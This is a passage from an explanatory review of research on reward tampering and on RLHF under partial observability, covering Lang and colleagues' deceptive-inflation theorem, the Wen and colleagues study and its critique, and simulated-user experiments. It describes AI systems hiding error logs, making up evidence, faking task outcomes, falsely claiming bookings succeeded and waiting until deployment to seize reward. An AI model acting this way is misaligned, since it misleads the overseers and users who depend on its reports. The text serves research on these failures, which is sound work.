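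This works well for a sensor that fails in particular places. But a labeller's blind spot depends on the state she is judging, not on where the agent is when it receives her verdict. If seven people judge the same photograph of a room with hidden mess, all seven will call it tidy. Everitt and colleagues say that mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions. Asking people does help if the question describes the state, since anyone told that the mess is in the cupboard can judge it with that in mind. The difficulty is then getting a true description.

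The second proposal, *quantilisation*, uses only the received reward. Instead of seeking the highest score, the agent chooses at random among the states that score above a threshold. If few of those states have falsely high scores, it will probably pick one that is genuinely good. Under the same generous assumptions, with at most 0.1% of states corrupt, Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent's average regret is at most about 0.06 per step.

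They tested this in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile gave a received reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while the goal tiles (one, two or four of them) each gave 0.9 for both. The table compares Q-learning, a standard algorithm, with a quantilising agent whose threshold was 0.8. The figures are averages over 100 runs of a million steps each. The last column shows the average true reward an agent would get by choosing among the high-scoring tiles with equal probability.

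| Goal tiles | Q-learning: received | Q-learning: true | Quantilising: received | Quantilising: true | Even draw: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.979 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.031 | 0.944 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.924 | 0.009 | 0.915 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

Judging by the received rewards alone, the two agents seem to do about equally well. With two or four goals, the quantilising agent's true reward is roughly what an even draw would give, though individual runs varied a great deal depending on which tile it drew. With one goal, the true reward is much lower than predicted. A threshold of 0.2 gave 0.378 in that case, even though both thresholds admit the same two tiles, so the single-goal results are hard to interpret.

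Quantilisation depends on failures that look like successes being rare. Everitt and colleagues speculate that it would help in a boat-racing game where an agent had learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, losing every race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent willing to give up that 20% could choose from a wide range of winning strategies. In other tasks, convincing failures may outnumber successes. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a version that starts from a trusted distribution over actions. If the average error under that distribution is at most c, and the agent draws from the best-looking fraction f of it, the agent overestimates the value of its choice by at most c/f on average. With an average error of 0.01, drawing from the top tenth limits the average overestimate to 0.1, but drawing from the top hundredth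 allows it to reach 1. They also ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate c.

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows which state it is in and that the corruption in each state stays fixed. They leave open what happens when the agent can alter the corruption. Their model also uses numerical rewards, whereas the theorems about human preferences deal with comparisons.

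### Valuing the modelled world

An agent gains nothing from a delusion box if it values the state of the world rather than its observations. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard responded to Ring and Orseau by proposing to build agents this way. His agent learns a model of its environment from its actions as well as its inputs, and calculates utility from that model. An agent that has just programmed the box to show an apricot can therefore trace the picture to the box and conclude that the plate is still empty.

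Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) compares this with watching a film. When Hibbard watches one, he updates his model of make-believe worlds but not his model of the real one. An agent of this kind might still experiment with the delusion box to learn how it works, but would have no reason to stay in it.

The proposal requires an accurate model of the environment. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that an agent with an inaccurate model would have much simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. The reply is fair, since any capable agent needs a good model anyway, but an accurate model of the environment does not tell the agent which states of it people want.

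Demski and Garrabrant describe a related idea from Daniel Dewey, the *observation-utility maximiser*. Suppose the designers put the reward calculation in a box inside the agent. One kind of agent predicts the box's future output and picks the plan with the highest prediction, so it gives a high rating to a plan to break into the box and set the output to its maximum. Dewey's agent instead feeds the expected outcome of each plan into the box as it is now, so tampering with the box later does not by itself raise a plan's score. In Demski and Garrabrant's view, this change removes a problem that a series of patches had failed to fix.

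However, Abram Demski sees a harder problem when the designers cannot write down the utility and the agent has to learn it from people. In *Stable Pointers to Value II* he imagines using labelled examples to teach a system to build bridges. If the system learns to recognise bridge-building in its camera input, it can meet its learned goal by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. The designers can label examples of this trick as failures, but they can't think of every trick in advance.

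Now suppose that the system first learns a model of the world by trying to predict it, and then learns from the labels which states of the model count as bridge-building. This is much better, because the system can reject an unanticipated trick for the right reason, which is that no bridge appears in the model. But the examples also fit another hypothesis, that "building a bridge" means whatever people labelled as building a bridge when they made the training data. Demski points out that this hypothesis will always fit at least as well as the intended one. More examples can't rule it out, because it predicts whatever label people give each one.

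Producing whatever gets labelled a bridge fits the labels at least as well as building a real bridge, but that does not settle which rule the system will learn. As with the tidy-looking rooms, a preference for simple rules may favour the intended rule if all the labels are correct, but labels that mistake a sham bridge for a real one favour the other. A system with an excellent model of the world would then have learned to produce whatever gets the label, because it modelled fallible labels accurately.

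*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes a similar argument about rewards. When people send a large reward because something in the world pleased them, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute this, because the pleasing events and the sending of rewards have always occurred together. An agent that concluded this would have an incentive to intervene in how rewards are sent.

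Demski suggests asking people about hypotheses as well as recorded cases. They might classify invented examples of bridge-building in worlds where nobody labels anything. A bridge can exist in such a world without anyone calling it one, so the two hypotheses give different answers. He is not sure how this would work in detail, and the system would have to explain its model in terms people can understand, which is a large problem in itself.

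Yudkowsky outlines two other approaches to the apricot. The first is to use the statistics of hidden causes to identify the apricot as a cause of the agent's inputs during a passive phase, before the agent can interfere with anything, and then to make the agent pursue that cause. The second is to widen the agent's range of action repeatedly, at first giving it an extra signal whenever it obtains the reward by a fake. The designers later switch the signal off to see whether the agent has learned to avoid fakes in general. He thinks the second approach would be easier to try, but worries that it might teach the agent only to avoid interfering with the reward itself. If someone else began to tamper with the button, he would have more hope for an agent that had identified the apricot.

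Even an agent that correctly takes its values from people may cause trouble. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care about nothing but the drug. An agent meant to satisfy human preferences might give people the drug because their preferences would then be very easy to satisfy.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Most of these arguments concern agents that by definition choose whatever maximises some quantity. Training on rewards may not produce such an agent. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that rewards in training strengthen whatever computations led to them, and that reward is not the optimisation target. A robot rewarded each time it puts rubbish in a bin may learn to go after rubbish when it sees some, without having any idea of the reward or a plan to get more of it.

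A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics*, relates Turner's claim to an ambiguity in the word "goal". A goal can be the states an agent tries to bring about, or the metric training uses to measure its success. If training stops before deployment, the agent keeps acting to bring about its target states but no longer learns from the metric. The fact that training maximised a metric therefore doesn't show that the trained agent aims for a high score on it.

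Two further points support the objection. Proofs that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward usually assume that the agent tries every action in every situation, which no real robot does. An agent that already cares about clean floors might also understand that pressing its reward button would make it more likely to press the button again, and so to clean fewer floors. That would give it a reason to leave the button alone.

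This is a good argument against assuming that a trained agent will seize the button, but a much weaker one against expecting it to fake apricots. If rewards strengthen whatever led to them, then a labeller who rewards a fake because she cannot recognise it strengthens faking. The robot that cares about clean floors came from training that rewarded the intended behaviour, but a labeller with a partial view also rewards some unintended behaviour. The robot that put its hand in front of the camera did not need a concept of a reward or a labeller to learn to do so.

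### Planned and reinforced fakes

A policy can therefore come to fake a good outcome in two ways. It may represent the fact that the labeller sees only a photograph, infer that mess in a cupboard would not show, and hide the mess for that reason. Or it may push things into a cupboard by chance, receive a "good" label, and become more likely to do it again. The comparison between faking and cleaning applies in both cases. A policy that plans makes the comparison in advance, using its own estimates of d and L. A policy that doesn't plan can still end up faking, because training strengthens whichever behaviour has brought in more reward on average.

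A planner can choose the fake without ever having tried it. It needs to know how labels are produced, and it can learn that from harmless experience, such as noticing that labels depend on where the camera points. Ring and Orseau assume this learning has already happened, since they start with an agent that believes in the delusion box. A planner can also wait. Demski and Garrabrant mention that a system might behave as intended throughout training and take control of its reward only after deployment. A training record without fakes would not rule this out.

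A fake that is merely reinforced has to occur before training can strengthen it. If random variation in a robot's behaviour produces a successful fake once in 10,000 episodes, a training run of 1,000 episodes has less than a 10% chance of containing one, but a run of 100,000 should contain about ten. If a fake needs five unusual steps in a row, each with a chance of one in ten, and only the complete sequence earns a reward, it will turn up about once in 100,000 attempts. Fakes are much easier to find when incomplete versions also earn some reward. A hand that partly overlaps the object in the image may look a little more like a grasp than a hand beside it, so small accidental improvements could lead the policy to the full fake step by step.

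An agent also has to learn honest work through exploration, and it does that work badly at first. With the earlier figures and a penalty of 5, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time earns 0.4 by honest work and 0.3 by faking. At the start of training, when it succeeds perhaps 10% of the time, honest work earns 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 and faking still earns 0.3. If the policy discovers faking this early, it may stop attempting honest work before it succeeds often enough for honest work to earn more. The same penalty would deter a planner from faking if the planner foresaw its own improvement and cared about later rewards.

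The two kinds of policy should also react differently to change. If the developers announce a new penalty, a planner that learns of it can adjust at once, but a reinforced policy adjusts only after some of its fakes have been penalized. Moving the camera could, in principle, tell the two apart, because a planner can look for the new blind spot, while a policy that has only learned to hold its hand in a certain place will probably keep it there until further training corrects it.

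The distinction is less clear for language models. Before reinforcement learning, they are trained on a lot of text, some of which describes rewards, tests and the people who mark them. A model may therefore already be able to reason about what an evaluator will see, so its first fake need not come from random exploration. If that reasoning leads to a higher reward, training can strengthen both the reasoning and the fake.

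## Deceptive inflation and overjustification in training on human preferences

At NeurIPS 2024, Lang and colleagues published a theorem about policies that look best to the labeller under RLHF but aren't actually the best. Compared with the best policy, any such policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation means that the labeller overestimates the policy's results more. Overjustification means that the labeller underestimates its results less, but the policy gives up some real value.

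In *33*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, told Filan about a child who has to clean the house to illustrate deceptive inflation and overjustification, respectively. A child who would rather play can sweep the dirt under the couch, so the house seems cleaner than it is. Or he can keep carrying his broom through the living room to show his parents that he is working, although the detour takes time and they are trying to watch television.

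### What the labeller believes

In the choice model of Lang and colleagues, the labeller sees a sequence of observations o and forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each sequence of states s that could lie behind it. She may reach this belief by careful reasoning or by habit, since the theorem holds for any belief. She then compares the returns she expects. If O(s) is what she sees when s happens, the observed return of s is

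G_obs(s) = the sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

Suppose the labeller watching the robot hand thinks an apparent grasp has a 90% chance of being real. A real grasp is worth 2 and a miss 0, so the observed return is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, whether the hand has the ball or only hovers in front of it. With β = 1, she prefers either clip to an obvious miss about 86% of the time.

A developer who assumes that she saw everything will fit returns to these choices in the usual way. If P is the probability that she prefers s to s′, the fitted difference between them is

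(1/β) × ln(P / (1 − P)) = G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′)

For the hand, ln(0.86/0.14) is about 1.8, so the developer concludes that hovering in front of the ball is worth 1.8 more than missing it. Comparing every sequence s with the same s′ gives the observed return of each sequence, up to an added constant. With enough comparisons, standard RLHF therefore finds the policy with the highest average observed return.

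This derivation requires deterministic observations: a given state must always look the same. If the camera sometimes blurs at random, the labeller's choice probability is an average over several possible images, and taking its logarithm no longer gives the difference in average observed return. The derivation also assumes that the learner can assign any total reward to any sequence. Many reward models add up a reward for each state, and the observed return can't always be written as such a sum.

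### Two errors and two failures

Lang and colleagues separate the labeller's mistakes by direction. For a sequence s, the overestimation and underestimation errors are

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

A policy's errors are the averages of these over the sequences it produces. Both can be above zero even when the labeller is right on average. In the example of the thousand tidy-looking rooms, 50 have mess in a cupboard, and a labeller who knows this proportion values every room at 0.95. She underestimates each of the 950 tidy rooms by 0.05 and overestimates each of the 50 messy rooms by 0.95. Both errors average 0.0475 per room, so they cancel.

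The two failures compare one policy with a reference policy, which in the theorem is the policy with the highest true return:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its average observed return are both higher than the reference policy's.
- A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its average true return are both lower than the reference policy's.

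The condition on observed return comes from Park and colleagues' definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve some outcome other than the truth. In RLHF, that outcome is a high observed return.

The definition of overjustification includes the condition on true return because correcting an underestimate is normally good. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour each week. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning what to do next. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would inform the adviser better but leave no time for planning.

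### The theorem and its proof

Let J be a policy's average true return and J_obs its average observed return, and let E⁺ and E⁻ now stand for its average errors. Assume that observations are deterministic, that the policy chosen by RLHF does not have the highest J, and that the truly best policy does not have the highest J_obs. Then the RLHF policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best policy. The proof takes four steps:

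1. For any sequence, E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G. At most one of the errors is above zero, and it equals the size of the gap.
2. Averaging over a policy's sequences gives E⁺ − E⁻ = J_obs − J.
3. The RLHF policy has a higher J_obs than the truly best policy and a lower J, so J_obs − J is larger for the RLHF policy.
4. E⁺ − E⁻ is therefore larger too, which is possible only if E⁺ is higher or E⁻ is lower. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

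The same steps show that the RLHF policy's gain in observed return plus its loss in true return equals the rise in E⁺ plus the fall in E⁻.

The theorem doesn't show that RLHF will fail, since the best policy may also be the one that looks best. The proof requires only that one policy looks better than another but is worse, so the theorem should apply to any method that selects policies by how good they look. Emmons told Filan that he thought so too, but would want to check the mathematics. Such a general result gives little information about which error to expect or how large it will be, so Lang and colleagues use two examples to show this.

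### A hidden error message

In the CUDA example, the agent first installs the graphics drivers, which earns 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, which succeeds with probability p. Success earns 10 points and failure loses 5. If the agent suppresses the error messages, a failure loses 5 + r points, where r is how much the labeller minds the concealment.

A successful installation always produces a message, so a log that doesn't mention CUDA means either a hidden failure or no attempt. Let p_hide be the probability the labeller gives to the hidden failure. The observed return of that log is then

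1 − p_hide × (5 + r)

If the agent logs a failure openly, the return is 1 − 5 = −4, and the labeller knows it. Open and hidden attempts differ only when the installation fails, so hiding looks better than open logging when

p_hide < 5 / (5 + r)

When r = 1, training favours concealment over open logging unless the labeller is more than 83% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure. When r = 5, being 50% sure is enough. The table shows the average returns for p = 0.5 and r = 1.

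| After installing the drivers | True return | Observed return, p_hide = 0.5 | Observed return, p_hide = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA, log openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |

At p_hide = 0.5, training selects the agent that hides errors. The labeller overestimates this agent's return by 1.5 on average, whereas she would estimate the return from open logging correctly. Compared with open logging, hiding errors raises observed return by 1 and lowers true return by 0.5, which adds up to the 1.5 overestimate, consistent with the equation.

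At p_hide = 0.9, training selects open logging, which is in fact best. The labeller never gets to test her suspicion, because an agent that logs openly always leaves a message about CUDA. If she starts out too trusting, experience could correct her. When an agent hides errors, every missing message conceals a failure. Once she noticed this, her p_hide would approach 1, and the next round of training would favour open logging.

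If p, the probability that CUDA installs, is below one third, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But an attempt with hidden errors produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so it looks better than stopping however suspicious the labeller is. Standard RLHF therefore never selects stopping unless success is impossible.

With p = 0.1, r = 1 and p_hide = 0.9, training selects the agent that attempts the installation with open logging, because its observed return of −2.5 is higher than that of hiding errors (about −2.9) or stopping (−4.4). The labeller judges this agent correctly, so its true return is also −2.5. Stopping has a true return of 1, but she would underestimate it by 5.4 points because doing nothing looks like a hidden failure. The agent therefore shows overjustification, giving up 3.5 points to attempt an installation that will probably fail.

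### An unwanted log

In the other example, the agent installs the programming language Python for 1 point and can then try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. Success is worth 5 points and failure is worth −1. The default settings log errors but print nothing on success. A verbose setting prints a long confirmation, which the labeller would rather not read, so a verbose success is worth only 5 − r.

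A log that mentions only Python can mean that NumPy installed quietly or that the agent never tried. Let p_default be the probability the labeller gives to a quiet success. The observed return of this log is 1 + 5 × p_default. A verbose attempt has an average return of p × (6 − r), since the point for Python cancels the cost of a failure. Skipping NumPy therefore looks better than verbose logging when

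p_default > (p × (6 − r) − 1) / 5

With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the threshold is 0.3.

| After installing Python | True return | Observed return, p_default = 0.1 | Observed return, p_default = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try NumPy, default logging | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Try NumPy, verbose logging | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Skip NumPy | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

When the labeller is suspicious, the agent learns to use verbose logging to prove that it did the work, which lowers its true return by 0.5 points on average. With a trusting labeller, it learns to skip installing NumPy. She assumes that NumPy installed quietly and overestimates the agent's return by 4.5 points.

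In the NumPy example, default logging has the highest true return, but standard RLHF never selects it. When the installation succeeds, the log is the same as if the agent had skipped NumPy, and when it fails, the log also contains an error message, so skipping looks better on average whatever the labeller believes. Emmons told Filan that a well-chosen belief can lead to better behaviour, and the CUDA example with p = 0.5 is a case of this. But in the NumPy example, no belief leads standard RLHF to the best policy, although a learner that takes the labeller's beliefs into account can find it.

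Accurate beliefs improve the outcome here, but don't make it as good as it could be. If the agent always skips NumPy, a labeller who learns this will set p_default to 0, and training will then favour verbose logging. Filan suggested that people put up with overjustification because they have to worry about deception, and Emmons agreed that it can be seen as a downside of caution. Filan also said he rather liked the idea of a robot making an effort to keep him informed. Emmons replied that he wouldn't necessarily class overjustification as a new danger, and that it shows a trade-off between staying informed and getting the task done.

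The definition of overjustification covers more than this trade-off, however. Lang and colleagues record the agent that skips NumPy as showing both deceptive inflation and overjustification, even though it gives the labeller no useful information. With default logging, the labeller sometimes underestimates a quiet success. The agent that skips NumPy has no successes to underestimate, so its underestimation error is 0. Its true return is also lower, so it meets both conditions for overjustification.

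### How well the simulations matched

Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds with an artificial labeller. They gave the learner the labeller's exact choice probabilities for each pair of sequences, fitted a reward to every state, and computed the best policy for those rewards. They kept p at 0.5 and varied r and the labeller's belief.

Unlike the predictions for CUDA, those for NumPy had four exceptions. In all four, the agent learned verbose logging where the theory predicted that it would skip the installation, possibly because the simulated learner had to give each state a fixed reward. If the agent tries to install NumPy without Python and fails, its observed return is 1 point lower than if it had done nothing. If it has already installed Python, failure lowers the observed return by 1 + 5 × p_default, because it also removes the chance that the labeller will assume a quiet success.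 No fixed reward for failure can match both reductions, and a compromise penalises failure after installing Python too little, which would favour trying to install NumPy over skipping it.

In each of four settings, all ten training runs led to the same policy. This strongly supports the algebra, but it is not evidence about people, because the artificial labeller follows the choice model by design.

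### When the best policy is overestimated

An overestimated policy can still be the best one available. Lang and colleagues show this with four actions, a, b, c and d, which normally lead to outcomes of the same name. Suppose the outcomes are worth 10, 8, 2 and 0, in that order, and action a leads to outcome d half the time. The labeller can't tell outcome a from b or c from d, and thinks the two outcomes in each pair are equally likely, so she values a or b at 9 and c or d at 1. Training selects action b because it always leads to an outcome she values at 9. She overestimates it, since its true value is 8, but it is still the best choice because action a is worth only 5 on average.

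A policy can also be better than it looks and still be a poor choice. Let outcomes a, b, c and d be worth 10, −100, 5 and 4 respectively, and let action d occasionally lead to b. The labeller now values a or b at −45 and c or d at 4.5. Training selects c, which is worth slightly more than she thinks, but action a would have earned 10. She rates a poorly because it looks the same as b.

If d is worth 12 instead of 4, training still selects c for the same reason, but the labeller now overestimates c, valuing it at 8.5. An audit that compared her estimates with the real results would find an underestimate when d is worth 4 and an overestimate when d is worth 12, although the same thing went wrong in both cases. To discover the problem, the auditors would also need to know what the agent could have achieved.

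A policy may even sacrifice value to hide bad luck. In another of the paper's examples, an episode starts at random in state a, b or c, and the labeller can't tell a from b. From a, the agent can go straight to c or pass through b first. Passing through b reveals that the episode started in a, but going straight to c looks the same as starting in b.

Let a be worth −10, b worth 1 and c worth 0, with γ = 0.9, and suppose the labeller thinks both explanations of the direct route are equally likely. The direct route has an observed return of −4.5, and the route through b has −9.1. So the agent goes straight to c, giving up the value of b to conceal a bad start it didn't cause. If a is instead worth 10 and b −1, the agent passes through b at a loss to show that it had a good start.

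### Objections to the model

Emmons told Filan that the definition of deceptive inflation deliberately makes no claim about what goes on inside the agent, although the word "deceptive" may suggest that the agent wants to mislead someone. A robot meets the definition if it learns by trial and error to do things that give people false beliefs and earn it better feedback. The definition therefore covers fakes that a policy can learn through reinforcement without any concept of a labeller, so finding deceptive inflation is not evidence of planning.

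Whether a policy is deceptive in this sense depends on the labeller as well as the agent. Filan and Emmons discussed a robot that opens a refrigerator door, after which a person somehow concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. Emmons thought the definition matches ordinary usage best for policies produced by optimisation. Training would select for opening the door only if the person's mistake led to better feedback, and in that case he was willing to call it deception.

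Whether a policy counts as deceptive also depends on the reference policy. Filan pointed out that the truly best policy might tell people a great deal, so an ordinary policy would count as deceptive merely for telling them less. A policy that misleads people would not count as deceptive if the best policy misled them more.

Emmons said he and his coauthors had considered letting users of the definition choose their own reference policy. They decided against it because the choice can change what the definition means, and he believed the theorem would no longer hold for an arbitrary reference. A weak reference policy can look worse and be worse than the trained one, and the proof does not cover that case. Using the best policy as the reference also avoids some absurd results. A robot that does nothing leaves people ignorant of the names in a phone book, but this doesn't make it deceptive, because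 the names don't affect the return.

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people are not logistic choosers. They regard the assumption as optimistic because it lets the learner infer exactly how strongly the labeller prefers one thing to another from how often she chooses it. If training fails even with such informative choices, they expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. This is plausible but not certain, because a real labeller's errors could offset one another.

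They also show that changing how the labeller chooses can't always solve the problem. Their example has the same structure as a robot that can tidy a room, hide the mess or leave it where it is. Hiding always makes the room look tidy, while tidying occasionally fails and leaves it looking messy. The learner gives a tidy room and one with hidden mess the same score, however the labeller chooses. If that score is higher than the score for a messy-looking room, hiding scores best because it never fails. If it is lower, leaving the mess scores best. The labeller wants the robot to tidy, but tidying never scores higher than both alternatives.

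A related simplification is that the labeller has a belief about the entire sequence of states. Nobody has a probability for every possible state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest that practical work should instead model what people expect about the features they care about. The theorem would still hold with this change, since its proof requires only a number for how good each observation seems to the labeller.

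The examples are also tiny, with seven states in the CUDA case. Lang and colleagues deliberately kept them simple to isolate the cause, and imagine the same effect in larger systems with logs thousands of lines long. The examples show that both failures can happen under standard RLHF, but not how often they do. The theorem also concerns the policy that RLHF would find with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and Emmons acknowledged that the team had not analysed how training reaches that policy. A partly trained policy may not yet look better than the truly best one, and the proof would not then apply to it. When Filan asked about further work, Emmons suggested measuring how common these failures are in practice and checking whether known cases of AI deception have the causes described in the paper.

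## What experiments with language models have shown

Experiments provide only limited evidence that language models learn to look better than they are, and the best-known study with real people has drawn serious criticism.

A blind spot is only one possible reason a trained model wins approval for bad work. A confident argument may have persuaded the labeller, or the label may come from a program that tests too little, although its designers could have made it test more.

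### People with three minutes to judge

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could judge a language model's work before and after the model was trained with RLHF. In one task, Llama-2-7B, a small open model, chose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the other, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote a Python program to solve a given problem. Both tasks had a known standard of correctness. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers to the story questions, and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each.

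Wen and colleagues trained with automatic rewards, not labels from the people in the study. For the story questions, they used two reward models in separate runs, one fitted to people's judgements of arguments about such stories and the other to general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The rule's results had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

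After training, evaluators judged the work of both versions of the model on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had produced it. They were paid more for correct verdicts. For the story questions, thirty-five people hired online, experienced in reading and answering questions, had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. At 250 words a minute, a story of this length takes about fifteen minutes to read, so they must have left most of it unread. For the programs, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes each and could write and run their own tests.

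| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but the models' correctness barely improved in any of them. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points with the reward model for the story task and by 18.3 points in programming. These rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so the increase can't come from the trained model failing on different questions. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF, though the study counted "not sure" as a rejection.

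Wen and colleagues checked some other explanations. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF, depending on the setting, so the result did not depend on a few gullible people. The evaluators did not become careless either, since they used their full three minutes on the stories both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). When the researchers trained models with true correctness as the reward, the acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the effect, rather than training as such.

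The evaluators' comments suggest how training changed the models' output. Both versions of the story model made up evidence, but people found the trained version's made-up evidence more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators thought of.

In the programming task, the evaluators could see the whole program and could have found the errors with enough time, so they misunderstood the program rather than being unable to see part of it. The training label, however, depended on only two tests, so a correct program and a wrong one that passed both got the same label. This was a flaw in the testing, since many more tests were available. The story task seemed to involve both persuasion and unread text until other researchers looked at the code.

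### Missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on the study they examine in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). When they repeated the training on story questions, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Before RLHF, the model had already answered "B" to 88.5% of the questions.

Chandna and colleagues traced this to missing text. During training, the model received only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o to compare the full stories with the shortened ones, and it found that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models received none of the story and scored each argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself.

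The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The limit on input length cut off the end of the problem description in 30% to 35% of cases. The model's programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training on story questions with the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and gave both the model and the reward model the full story. They also had the model reason before answering and revised the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

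In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but removed the text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance. Because it did not fall while the reward rose, they concluded that there was no reward hacking (scoring higher on the reward without doing what it was meant to measure). Their criterion, which requires accuracy to fall, is narrower than the original claim that approval rises without an improvement in correctness. A model that argues more convincingly for guessed answers would fit that claim even if its accuracy never fell.

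The same run also weakens one of the criticisms. Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking in the original setup entirely to the missing text, but the reward hacking did not return when they removed the text again. The new model or the new instructions must therefore have made some difference. Chandna and colleagues did not run the experiment that would separate their effects, because each run took about three days on eight expensive processors. They also did not repeat the human evaluation, the runs with the other reward model, or the training on programming.

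Chandna and colleagues consider it clear in theory that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. But they argue that the study reveals little about standard RLHF with paid labellers, and that its reported effects are probably much too large.

The original authors stand by their claim, replying that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design and that they never instructed, fine-tuned or directly rewarded a model to deceive people. They say they withheld the story to imitate labellers who have no time to check a long text, and that many developers cut inputs short because they cannot afford to train on long ones.

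The reply would be more convincing if the paper had explained these choices. A table in its appendix does list the reward models' inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the inputs to the model being trained, which did receive part of it. Readers could therefore easily have taken the list for shorthand.

Nobody has challenged the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong outputs after the model was trained. But the claim that ordinary RLHF caused this does not hold for the story task, because the model was not given the text it had to answer questions about, and a competent developer would normally provide it. The evidence from the programming task is stronger. About two thirds of the problem descriptions were complete, and even the critics would be somewhat surprised if cutting the rest short explained most of the effect.

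The mistake in the story task is relevant to partial observability because the reward model was never given the story, so it could not distinguish a real quotation from an equally plausible invention. Training produced arguments that exploited this blind spot, and they also fooled people who had the story but too little time to read it.

But the model had hardly more information than its labeller, so it could seldom do better than guess and had almost no honest way to earn a high reward. The theory is mainly about a policy that has more information than its labeller, and neither team tested that case. Wen and colleagues withheld most or all of the story from both the model and its labeller, and Chandna and colleagues supplied it to both. An experiment that gave the full story to the model but not to the reward model would show whether a model that can find the right answer still learns to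 bluff.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. The probe worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on their own model. They concluded that a detector tested on deliberately built examples may fail on behaviour that arises unintentionally. If the critics are right, however, Wen and colleagues' model is also partly an artificial example.

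Fluri also co-authored *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a position paper which argues that many studies of this general kind are not yet a sound basis for critical safety decisions. The dispute over the missing stories illustrates the problem. The paper in that dispute had passed peer review at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and its main flaws emerged only when someone tried to reuse the code.

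### Simulated users and a failed booking

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner example of a blind spot. In this study, a language model rather than a real person played the user and rated another model's replies.

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and behaved almost entirely well at the start. The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these examples, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. Their training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, uses separate good and bad examples, so no labeller has to compare pairs.

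They did this in four settings, with 128,000 starting situations in total.

| Setting | Starting situations | What the simulated user lacked | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a trip, event or table | 12,800 | Any sign that the booking had failed | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice about trying something risky | 25,600 | Drawbacks that the model left out | To make the user more likely to try it |
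| Therapy-style conversation | 76,800 | Nothing said or done in the conversation | To encourage the harmful habit |
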